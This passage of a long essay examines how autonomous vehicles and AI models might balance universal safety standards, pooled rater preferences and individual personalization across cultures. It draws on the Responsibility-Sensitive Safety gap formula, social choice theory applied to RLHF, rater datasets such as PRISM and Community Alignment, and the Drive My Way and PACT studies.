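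When a car doesn't yield at a crosswalk, the pedestrian bears nearly all the danger. A universal rule could require the car to slow down enough to stop if the pedestrian stepped out. With the same response time and braking, a car needs about 32 meters to stop from 50 kilometers per hour, but only about 10 meters from 25. Once it has slowed down, the car could follow local custom, stopping in a town where pedestrians expect it to and passing slowly in one where they prefer to wait. The rule would forbid driving past at full speed in either town, however reliably pedestrians stay back. Local law may give the car less choice, as Japan's does.

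A universal standard would work better if it set the level of protection a pedestrian should have and let the car's movements vary as needed to provide it. Requiring every car to stop for every pedestrian might be simpler, but where few drivers yield, it could create the danger that Japanese motorists mentioned most often, which is that an oncoming car fails to stop.

### One formula with local settings

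Engineers have worked out a rule of this kind for one car following another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from five common-sense rules: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way unless others give it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. They then express the rules mathematically so that engineers can prove whether a car obeys them.

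For two cars traveling in the same direction in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

The terms are:

- d is the distance in meters from the front of the rear car to the back of the car ahead. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car, in meters per second.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time in seconds.
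- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the gentlest braking the rear car may use after that.
- b_max is the hardest braking the rear car assumes the front car might use.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking assumed for it, and travels v_f² / (2 b_max) before it stops. The rear car may be speeding up before it responds. It travels the distance in the first two terms during its response time, and the distance in the third term while it brakes to a stop. The cars don't collide if the gap is at least the difference between their stopping distances.

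Suppose both cars are traveling at 14 meters per second, with a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8, all in m/s². With a response time of one second, the safe gap is

14 + 1.5 + 36.125 − 12.25 = 39.375 meters

With a response time of half a second, it falls to about 25 meters. The other settings matter as well:

| Change from the first row | Safe gap at 14 m/s |
|---|---|
| None (response time 1 s, b_min = 4, b_max = 8) | 39 m |
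| Response time of 0.5 s | 25 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 27 m |
| Front car assumed to brake at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| Front car assumed able to stop instantly | 52 m |

If the gap becomes too small, perhaps because another car has cut in, the rear car has until the end of its response time to react. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead never brakes harder than b_max or rolls backward. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified such distance rules, using software to check each step of the proof, and also covers cars driving toward each other. These proofs take the settings as given and don't show that they match a real road.

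Some settings have nothing to do with culture. Response time, for example, is a property of the car, and entering half a second for a car that takes a full second would invalidate the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the settings could differ on wet or icy roads and between robotic and human drivers. The setting b_max seems most open to local variation, because it is a guess about other people's cars and driving.

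Developers could make that guess differently in each country while keeping the risk the same. They would choose b_max so that

P(front car brakes harder than b_max) ≤ ε

where P is the probability, measured in that country, for an occasion when the front car brakes, and ε (epsilon) is a small number that applies everywhere, such as one in a thousand. If one braking in a thousand exceeds 8 m/s² in one country and 6 m/s² in another, where the cars have older brakes, the safe gaps with a one-second response time are 39 and 35 meters. The shorter gap doesn't mean that anyone has valued a life less, because the chance that the assumption fails is the same in both places. If developers raised ε in the second country because people there were used to danger, they would be giving its residents less protection. In Donaldson and Dunfee's terms, ε belongs with the hypernorms. (Equal values of ε still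 wouldn't guarantee equal numbers of deaths, since drivers brake more often in some places and crashes there may be worse.)

### Who chooses the settings

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to fix the settings, because these determine what road users may assume about each other. They also reject extreme caution, because a car that treats every vehicle ahead as able to stop instantly can't take part in normal traffic. Even a 25-meter gap takes 1.8 seconds to cover at 14 meters per second, and in a city where drivers fill any gap longer than one second, the car would keep dropping back as others moved in. Its developers would then face commercial pressure to shorten the gap, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them.

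National regulators would protect people unevenly. WHO found that only six countries had laws that met its best practice on all five of these risks: speeding, drink driving, motorcycle helmets, seat belts and child restraints. In a foreword to its report, Michael Bloomberg, whose foundation funded it, wrote that nearly 80 countries had no laws at all on vehicle safety standards. If each country chose its own ε, the people who already face the greatest danger might get the weakest protection. An international body could set ε, perhaps through legal standards for automated driving, and national authorities could measure how cars brake on their roads. WHO already promotes consistent safety standards for new kinds of vehicle, including autonomous ones.

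### Whose custom is the standard?

The main objection is that a standard presented as universal is often just one country's custom. Leibo and colleagues have a similar worry about aligning AI with supposedly universal values. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives the objection some support. It starts from the "duty of care" in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this duty follows social norms that are fluid and that courts clarify over time. They also reject one very cautious way of changing lanes because most societies would find it excessive, so their idea of reasonable care already depends on what drivers are used to. A rule that drivers should wait to be given the right of way could leave a car stranded at a junction where everyone gets through by edging forward.

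The interviews have the same weakness. When experts from rich countries call a foreign driving habit unsafe, they may be right, or they may be reacting to a habit that is merely unfamiliar to them.

Defenders of a single standard can reply that a rule's origin doesn't determine whether it protects people. A helmet protects a rider's head in Bangkok whichever country first required one, and a car's stopping distance depends on its speed and brakes in every country. Concern about road deaths isn't limited to rich countries either. In July 2026 the member states of the United Nations adopted a declaration that commits them to the "safe system" approach, which means designing roads, vehicles and speed limits so that people survive the mistakes everyone makes. The declaration makes it hard to dismiss that aim as a Western preference, although governments don't always speak for their residents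 and the declaration doesn't settle whether a car should keep 25 or 39 meters from the one ahead.

This reply works only for rules that demonstrably prevent harm. It doesn't justify exporting German restraint with the horn, or American ideas about how much room drivers owe each other when a slower merge would be no safer. Anyone who wants to add a rule to the universal standard should have to show what harm it prevents in the places where it will apply, and account for any harm it would cause by being too strict. If the required gap is so long that driverless cars can't operate in a crowded city, its residents will keep traveling with human drivers. If those drivers are more dangerous than the driverless cars would be, the stricter standard will lead to more deaths.

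## The case for combining everyone's preferences

A worldwide standard would be harder to dismiss as one country's custom if people around the world had helped to choose it. If a company deploys one agent in a hundred countries, people in all of them have to live with its conduct. It seems fair for each country to be represented among the agent's raters, and for developers to combine the ratings by a rule that even the losing side could accept.

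Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, add that a varied group is less likely to overlook something important, and that people are more likely to accept a system they had a say in. They want developers to borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision. They start with the stakeholder population, meaning everyone the system will affect. For a driverless car, that includes pedestrians and other drivers as well as passengers, and also small children, who may need someone else to speak for them. Since developers can't ask everybody, they could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives to give feedback on their behalf.

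The usual practice, fitting one reward model to all the ratings at once, is much cruder.

### What pooling does to the smaller region

Suppose raters compare an assertive merge with a cautious one, and 70% of the raters come from region A and 30% from region B. If 90% of A's raters and 20% of B's prefer the assertive merge, its share of the whole pool is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score the assertive merge ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8 points, above the cautious one. As in the earlier crosswalk example, the agent will follow the pooled majority everywhere, including in region B, where 80% of raters prefer the cautious merge.

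| Training data | Share preferring the assertive merge | Its lead in score | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% from A, 30% from B | 69% | 0.80 | Merges assertively in both |
| Half from each | 55% | 0.20 | Merges assertively in both |
| 30% from A, 70% from B | 41% | −0.36 | Merges cautiously in both |
| Any mixture, with the region as an input | 90% in A, 20% in B | 2.20 in A, −1.39 in B | Merges assertively in A, cautiously in B |

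One region always loses, and rebalancing the pool of raters only changes which one. The agent's conduct changes when B's share of the raters passes 57%, so the result depends on how developers define "fair representation". They could weight regions equally, by population, or by how many people will meet the cars, and each choice could lead the agent to behave differently.

With the region as an input, 87% of raters in the original pool would get the merge they prefer, up from 69%. The other 13% are the cautious minority in A and the assertive minority in B.

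The agent's behavior also depends on how strongly it is trained. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that developers usually penalize an agent for straying too far from its starting behavior. If the agent began by choosing each kind of merge half the time, a 0.8-point lead for the assertive merge might lead it to choose that merge 69% of the time under gentle training and 98% under training five times as strong. Gentle training preserves some of the disagreement, but other drivers in either region would find it hard to predict a car that randomly merges assertively 69% of the time.

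Some developers discard the disagreement before training. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice in each comparison. In this example, every comparison would then favor the assertive merge, and the data would not show that anyone in B had objected.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the ratings but doesn't reach the reward model. The rater's region is hidden context in the first three rows of the table. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count, named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An option's Borda count here is its average share of wins:

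BC(a) = the average, over the other options b, of P(a preferred to b)

The proof starts from the point where fitting stops, when no small change in any score would reduce the penalty. At that point, the model's predicted average win rate for each option matches the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so an option with a higher actual win rate must also have a higher score.

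The Borda count follows the majority when there are two options, but it may not when there are three. Suppose that, for a car at a crosswalk, 60% of raters rank driving on first, slowing down second and stopping last. The other 40% rank slowing down first, stopping second and driving on last.

| | Against driving on | Against slowing down | Against stopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
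| Slowing down | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Stopping | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Slowing down gets the highest score, although 60% of raters would rather the car drove on. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring broad acceptability over strong support. Critics say the rule favors bland options. That may be a fault in a chatbot's prose, but at a crosswalk there are good reasons to choose the option that nobody ranks last.

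One drawback is that the result depends on which other options the raters see. Suppose the raters also see a fourth option, driving on slightly faster, and everyone ranks it just below driving on. Driving on now wins 73% of its comparisons on average and slowing down wins 60%, so the agent drives on, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original three options. Conitzer and colleagues warn that such near-copies are common among chatbot responses, and a planner that proposes many similar paths would create the same problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many similar alternatives, but developers still have to decide what counts as similar.

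These results assume that the reward model can give every option whatever score fits best, but real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model of this kind can rank option A below option B even when every rater prefers A.

### How much people mind

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate a different weakness with a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their ratings to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the advice for most users and badly harms the few who can't afford college without help.

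Suppose, to use invented numbers, that mentioning the grant leaves 80% of users 1 point worse off and the rest 10 points better off. The average user gains 1.2 points, but four ratings in five go against mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data, because a rater who barely minds and a rater who minds a great deal give the same answer. The same could be true of the merges. If an assertive merge saves drivers in A two seconds and terrifies drivers in B, the reward model will still score it 0.8 points higher.

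Asking people how strongly they feel is an obvious fix, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third rater answers honestly, the average is 5. If that rater reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted. The median is 6 either way, so developers who use medians remove this incentive, but they also ignore how far the third rater is from the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

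Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. Its developers tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. They used a statistic that approaches 1 when the responses alone explain the scores. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings, but only 0.53 for the mixture, which indicated that something besides the responses was affecting the ratings. With driving data, the method might reveal which maneuvers raters disagree about even if nobody had recorded where the raters live, but it couldn't match the opposing views to places.

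### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Developers who reject the Borda count have many other rules to choose from, and the choice can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Ranking, best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 4 |
| X, Z, Y | 4 |
| Y, Z, X | 9 |
| Z, X, Y | 4 |
| Z, Y, X | 2 |

The traditional Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Voters prefer X to Y by one vote, Y to Z by three, and Z to X by seven. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest, X's over Y, and Y wins.

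Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when people rank three or more options, the only rules for combining their rankings that meet four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails. The rule must work whatever the individual rankings are, always produce a consistent group ranking, follow any unanimous preference, and rank any two options using only people's views of those two.

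*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can train an agent while treating all raters equally. The word "unique" matters because the Borda count does treat raters equally, although it lets a third option affect the ranking of the other two, as happened when the car gained a fourth way to cross. Developers can still combine preferences, but when there are three or more options the theorem rules out a perfect rule, so they have to pick an imperfect one and defend it.

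Mishra considers a theorem by Amartya Sen more serious. Sen showed that giving people the final say over their own affairs can conflict with following unanimous preferences. Suppose the residents of two neighboring regions each want assertive cars at home, but care even more that cars across the border drive cautiously. If each region decides for itself, both will choose assertive cars, even though everyone would prefer cautious cars in both. The theorem is really a problem for purely local control. Where people care about what happens elsewhere, perhaps because they often drive there, they may all do better by deciding together.

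A lottery could also settle a circular majority. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set the odds so that, on average, no alternative would beat the result in a majority comparison. For the 23 voters, the lottery would pick Y with probability 7/11, X with probability 3/11 and Z with probability 1/11. A chatbot could answer a contested question this way, since different users would see different answers. The method would suit a self-driving car less well, because other drivers need to predict whether the car will let them in.

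### Protecting the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes a more egalitarian approach. The method first sorts raters into groups without predefined group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains a single agent by repeatedly finding the group that the agent currently serves worst, according to that group's reward model, and adjusting the agent in that group's favor.

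They also proved an impossibility result for the ordinary method. The loss that a group suffers because the agent follows one pooled reward model, instead of a model of the group's own, is at least

c × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how much more its preferences stand out than those of other groups, and c depends on the models and the training. A small group with unusual tastes does worst. The theorem rules out a single pooled reward model that serves such a group as well as its own model would. It leaves open a reward model that receives the group as an input, and because it gives only a minimum, the guaranteed loss may be tiny.

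An experiment suggests that the loss can be large. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play the part of raters from two groups with different tastes, and fitted one reward model to mixtures of their choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

At a ratio of 10 to 1, the model's verdicts went against the minority more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of the drop in agreement with the minority had already happened at 2 to 1, close to the 70–30 split between regions A and B.

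The evidence for the remedy is weaker. On the same two groups, agents trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's, compared with 55% and 45% for an agent trained on the 10-to-1 mixture. But MaxMin-RLHF used equal numbers of raters from each group, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on a 1-to-1 mixture, which scored 56% and 52%. This reduces the second group's advantage from 15 points to 8. In another pair of groups, the advantage was only one or two points for each group. The test used 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both supplied the ratings and judged the results.

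Applying the idea to regions A and B is also difficult because developers have to compare scores between groups to find the worst-served one, but raters' comparisons determine only the differences within each group. A's reward model scores the assertive merge 2.20 points above the cautious one, and B's scores it 1.39 points below. The ratings fit equally well whichever merge is set to zero in both models, but the method's result depends on that choice. If the cautious merge is set to zero, the assertive merge scores −1.39 in B, so the method selects the cautious merge. If the assertive merge is set to zero, the cautious merge scores −2.20 in A, so the method selects the assertive merge.

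One way around this is to measure minority regret, Xu and colleagues' term for how much a group loses compared with having an agent trained for that group alone. The arbitrary zero then cancels out. B's regret under the assertive merge is 1.39 and A's under the cautious merge is 2.20, so choosing the merge with the smaller maximum regret would make the agent assertive. But A's figure is larger only because its raters agree more, at 90% against 80%, and their level of agreement doesn't show who gets hurt. To protect the worst-served group on the road, developers would need a separate measure of harm that doesn't come from the comparisons, such as the risk of injury.

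### Raters in five countries

All these rules need raters from many places. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to supply them. Its 1,500 raters made 27,172 comparisons of responses from 21 language models. Only 1% of the comparisons were in a language other than English, and only Britain and the United States had samples balanced by age, sex and ethnicity.

Its largest successor is Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers, mostly at Meta, collected in 2025. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes its 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median rater held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 shared prompts. That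 overlap lets researchers test different voting rules on real disagreements.

A data-labeling company recruited the raters and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They completed ten training tasks, some with attention checks in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. In each conversation, a rater chose the best of four responses, then wrote the next message and chose again. Raters were instructed to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value, so the dataset is evidence of personal attitudes, not of norms in Bicchieri's sense.

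The pool is broad but far from representative. It was meant to cover users of generative AI, not all adults. The instructions were in English, so raters in every country needed some English. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 often needed help using the software, given by video call. Half of the French raters had at least some graduate education. Zhang, Milli and colleagues chose a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education as well. Xu and colleagues recommend treating a rater pool like a survey, with quotas and statistical weights, and publishing each rater's answers instead of an average. Community Alignment comes closer to this than earlier datasets did, but its difficulties show how hard it would be to recruit a pool for the whole world.

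### Answers that raters never see

Before collecting the dataset, the same team ran a survey that was closer to nationally representative. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. One was a language model's default response. For most requests, two of the others expressed opposing values and the third balanced them. Some sets contrasted traditional with secular values, and others contrasted survival values, which emphasize security, with self-expression.

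People's choices varied widely in every country. The 21 language models that answered the same requests in English varied much less, and nearly all their average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of the human participants had scores within the models' range.

That figure leaves out every choice of the default response, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice among the four responses would give 25%, so the default style was popular. Including it shifted people's scores toward self-expression. Preferences still varied a lot, but the figure doesn't show that models dissatisfy 59% of people.

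The models' uniformity limits what developers can learn from ratings. Developers usually generate the candidate responses independently, often from one model, and get several versions of the same thing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for support after a loss. Some users would like a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious rater can only choose the least bad, and no voting rule can recover the preference for a religious response because the dataset contains no evidence of it. In the tests, sets of four ordinary responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time, on average.

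Asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The difference carried over into an experiment in which the researchers tried to train a small Llama model to favor traditional values, using GPT-4o as a judge to pick the preferred responses. When one model generated the candidates in the ordinary way, the trained model seemed more traditional than the original in 49% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Candidates from PRISM's 21 models raised this to 56%, and the deliberately varied candidates raised it to 81%. The same judge supplied the training labels and scored the results, so 81% may overstate what people would notice. The comparison between the three methods is still sound, because they all used the same judge.

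The lesson also applies to driving. If a planner trained in region A proposes three slightly different assertive merges, recruiting more raters from region B won't help unless someone makes sure the options include a cautious merge.

### Asking the public more openly

Comparisons only let people react to what developers show them, but some projects invite people to say what they want in their own words. Zhang, Milli and colleagues began this way on Remesh, a platform where participants write answers and vote on each other's. About 200 people from each of the five countries took part. They judged responses to ten requests, and could describe a better response if they liked none of them. They also wrote their ideal responses to four more requests. The researchers read these and sorted them by the values they expressed. Based on this, they focused the later survey on the two contrasts.

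The samples were small and unrepresentative, and the participants influenced a research design, not the conduct of any deployed system. Conitzer and colleagues also discuss Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public help choose the written principles that guide a language model's training. A worldwide vote may work better for principles than for individual responses. For example, people in Nagano and São Paulo could debate how much risk a car may impose on a pedestrian without agreeing on how cars should merge.

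### When a fair average suits no place

Combining preferences across countries is a mistake for pure conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Most countries drive on the right, but cars in Britain should still drive on the left. The same problem can arise, to a lesser degree, with how large a gap a car waits for before merging. If drivers in one city expect others to merge into two-second gaps and drivers in another expect them to wait for six-second gaps, a car that always waits for a four-second gap will hold up traffic in the first city and alarm people in the second.

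Combining preferences works better when the compromise is itself good conduct. For example, a car could slow down at a crosswalk and then do what the pedestrian seems to expect. That may be many people's second choice, both in towns where drivers usually stop for pedestrians and in towns where they don't. Combining preferences also works better for decisions that countries have to make together, such as the standards for cars that cross their borders.

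Conitzer and colleagues accept that one system for everyone may be the wrong aim. Friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up, and countries could likewise train separate systems on their own citizens' ratings. Developers could also collect the ratings first and then identify groups from them, as in MaxMin-RLHF. But separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and systems with different goals may come into conflict. A less drastic option is to keep one system and give its reward model information about each rater. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using such a model to predict how a representative sample of people would rate each option, then combining the predictions by an openly stated rule. Developers could draw that sample from the whole world for some decisions and from one town for others.

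If the agent takes the region as an input, however, it behaves in the merging example just as it would if it followed local norms. A worldwide pool of preferences could also set the limits on local choice, such as the small probability ε in the safe-gap rule. That would answer the complaint that experts from a few rich countries set the standard, but it would not guarantee that the standard protects people. If 69% of the world's raters accepted a risk that fell mainly on pedestrians in region B, a vote would approve it, and anyone who thinks those pedestrians have a claim to equal safety would have to say the vote was wrong.

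The survey also gives reason to doubt that countries are the right groups to combine. For everyday requests to a chatbot, the five countries' distributions looked much alike, and the two contrasts in values explained little of the difference between them. People within each country disagreed widely, so the users of a separate chatbot for each country would disagree about as much as the users of a single shared one.

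## The case for following the person served

People within a country disagree so widely that a developer who knows only where a person lives will often guess wrong about what that person wants. Personalization, which means fitting an agent's behavior to the individual it serves, relies on better evidence. For example, a chatbot can ask its user how blunt to be, and a car can ask its passenger how fast to go or learn from how that person drives.

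Other labels can be as crude as nationality. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) gives the example of two people who both prefer "aggressive" driving but disagree about how closely to follow the car ahead or how often to change lanes. A Tesla owner writing for Electrek objected to preset driving modes for a similar reason. The owner could set exactly how far above the speed limit the car would drive, until a software update replaced that setting with five modes, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max".

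### What an average leaves out

Gârbacea argues that language models should learn each user's preferences, because a model trained on everyone's preferences serves an average user who may not exist. A reward model fitted to pooled ratings can favour the majority's preference on each question, and the mismatches add up for a user who is often in the minority. Someone in the minority on formality, length and number of caveats will get an answer that is unsuitable in all three respects.

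If 60% of users hold the majority view on each of five matters, and a user's view on one doesn't predict their view on another, then only about 8% of users (0.6⁵) hold the majority view on all five. A model that always follows the majority would fully suit only those users.

Averaging also discards the reasons for a choice. A rater who picks the shorter of two explanations may be an expert who needs no background, or a beginner in a hurry. Gârbacea lists the task, the user's expertise, values, culture and circumstances among the things that shape a preference. Even a separate profile for each user would miss something if it were fixed, because the same person may want every caveat when choosing a medical treatment and none when settling a bet.

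Gârbacea also answers several practical objections. Developers can keep one shared model and store a small set of extra parameters for each user, and a system called S-LoRA can serve thousands of these sets from one graphics processor. Some preferences shift with mood, but expertise and taste in style are fairly stable, and a system can adapt to each kind of preference at a different speed. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text, personalized models beat ordinary ones by 15% to 30%.

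Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That is plausible when an AI adjusts the length of an explanation to suit its user. But when an AI drives a car the way its passenger prefers, whether anyone loses depends on who else is on the road.

### A car that drives like its owner

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a driving model that adapts to individual drivers. Thirty people answered a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each person then drove through 20 scenarios in a simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. The scenarios included merging, overtaking and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

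The first step was to connect what people wrote with how they drove. One neural network turns a driver's written profile into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A second turns a short stretch of driving into an embedding of the same kind. Training pulls the two embeddings together if they belong to the same driver and pushes them apart if they don't. For a stretch of driving by driver m, the penalty is

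−log [ exp(sim(profile m, driving m) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(profile j, driving m) / τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two embeddings are, the sum runs over every driver j, and τ (tau) controls how sharply the networks separate close matches from poor ones. The fraction is the probability of matching this stretch of driving to the right profile. With 25 drivers, a blind guess has a 4% chance of being right and a penalty of 3.2. If the probability rises to 90%, the penalty falls to 0.1.

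Next, Wang and colleagues gave the profile's embedding, the camera image and the route to a model that could already drive. The model proposes an action, and an added component adjusts its speed and steering to suit the driver. Reinforcement learning rewards actions close to what that driver did in the same scene. The researchers also paired each driver's scenes with the profile of the least similar driver and scaled the target action to fit that other person, so that the model would learn to drive differently for different profiles.

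They trained this stage on 25 drivers and kept five for testing. For those five, the car had to infer a style from the questionnaire. The researchers had sorted all the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving, and they scored the model by how often a driver's car landed in the right cluster. Ten evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the car's driving resembled the person's. An earlier method, which gives each user a different balance of speed and comfort, served as the comparison:

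| Driver | Right cluster, *Drive My Way* | Right cluster, earlier method | Rating, *Drive My Way* | Rating, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seen in training) | 92% | 42% | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 (seen in training) | 92% | 58% | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 (unseen) | 83% | 25% | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 (unseen) | 83% | 33% | 8.0 | 3.5 |

There were three test routes for each of four types of scenario, so 92% is 11 routes out of 12 and 83% is 10. The difference is therefore one route per driver, which is far too little to measure how much worse the model does with drivers it hasn't seen. Its advantage over the earlier method is much larger.

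Matching the person's cluster shows only that the car drove like the person's type. The ratings are better evidence that it drove like the individual. Neither measure shows whether these people would have enjoyed riding in a car that drove as they do.

### When a preference conflicts with a local norm

*Drive My Way* takes no account of local custom. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) set custom against personal preference in PACT, a benchmark for language models. In each scenario, one person (the actor) can follow a local norm or their own preference in front of another person (the receiver), whose country supplies the norm. For example, a guest in India can wait for the host to begin eating or start while the food is hot, and a diner in the United States can tip 15–20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar.

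Borah and colleagues drew 6,640 situations from two existing collections of cultural norms and had GPT-4o write a plausible preference that conflicted with each norm. They placed the actor's home in the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one, and varied both people's age and gender, which gave 48 versions of each situation, or 318,720 in all. Four annotators checked a sample of 200 and found 96% usable. The researchers also varied whether only the actor, only the receiver or both preferred to depart from the norm.

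Six models then chose between following the culture and allowing the preference:

| Share of decisions that allowed the preference | First collection (CultureAtlas) | Second collection (NormAd) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Every model favored the norm overall, and Mistral hardly ever departed from it. The exact rates are much less certain. GPT's two identical figures look like a copying mistake, and Llama allowed the preference at least 74% of the time in a separate test that varied the demographic details in the prompt. Further training to follow instructions made Llama more likely to allow preferences and Mistral less likely.

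The receiver's wishes made a large difference. In a smaller test of larger models, the models allowed the preference an average of 1.9% of the time when only the actor wanted to depart from the norm, 8.7% when only the receiver did, and 26.2% when both did. So even when both people wanted to ignore the norm, these models usually answered that they should follow it.

The models also gave people more freedom in some countries than in others. Llama allowed personal preferences most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Borah and colleagues warn that this may reflect stereotypes in the training data, or the kinds of norms the collections contain for each country. Either way, someone in Bangladesh who wants to depart from a custom would probably get less support from Llama than someone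 in Australia.

### What 200 people said about the same choices

Borah and colleagues recruited 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to see how people make such choices. Each participant saw seven of the study's 63 scenarios and, for each one, said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The first answer is a personal preference, and the second is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation.

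What participants chose for themselves often differed from what they thought appropriate, and not always in the same direction. Brazilian participants chose the personal option 42.1% of the time but thought it appropriate only 30.0% of the time. In South Africa the figures were 33.9% and 41.1%, so participants there followed custom more often than they thought others required.

Agreement, meaning the share of people who gave the more common answer, was lowest when participants judged their own country:

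| Where the scenario took place | Would follow the norm | Thought the norm appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

This supports asking the individual, because national custom was the worst guide to the people who lived with it. An agreement of 80% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the published percentages imply groups of only five or six people, and five people choosing at random would show an average agreement of 69%.

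The instructions may also explain the higher agreement about foreign countries. They labeled which option followed the local expectation, and people who know little about a country may defer to that label. People may know more about when they can ignore a custom in their own country.

The study also gives some support to following local norms. The country where a scenario was set predicted people's choices better than anything else the researchers tested, while age and gender had no significant effect. But scenarios in different countries involved different norms, so part of the country's apparent influence may come from the type of norm, such as table manners or queuing.

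The models were poor at recognizing which questions divided people. Borah and colleagues had them answer as people of various countries, ages and genders, and checked whether the models' answers varied more on the questions where human answers varied more. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT, which would account for about 6% of the variation. Adding these demographic details brought Qwen's and OLMo's choices closer to human rates but moved DeepSeek's further away. A model evidently can't rely on a user's nationality, age and gender to tell what the user wants.

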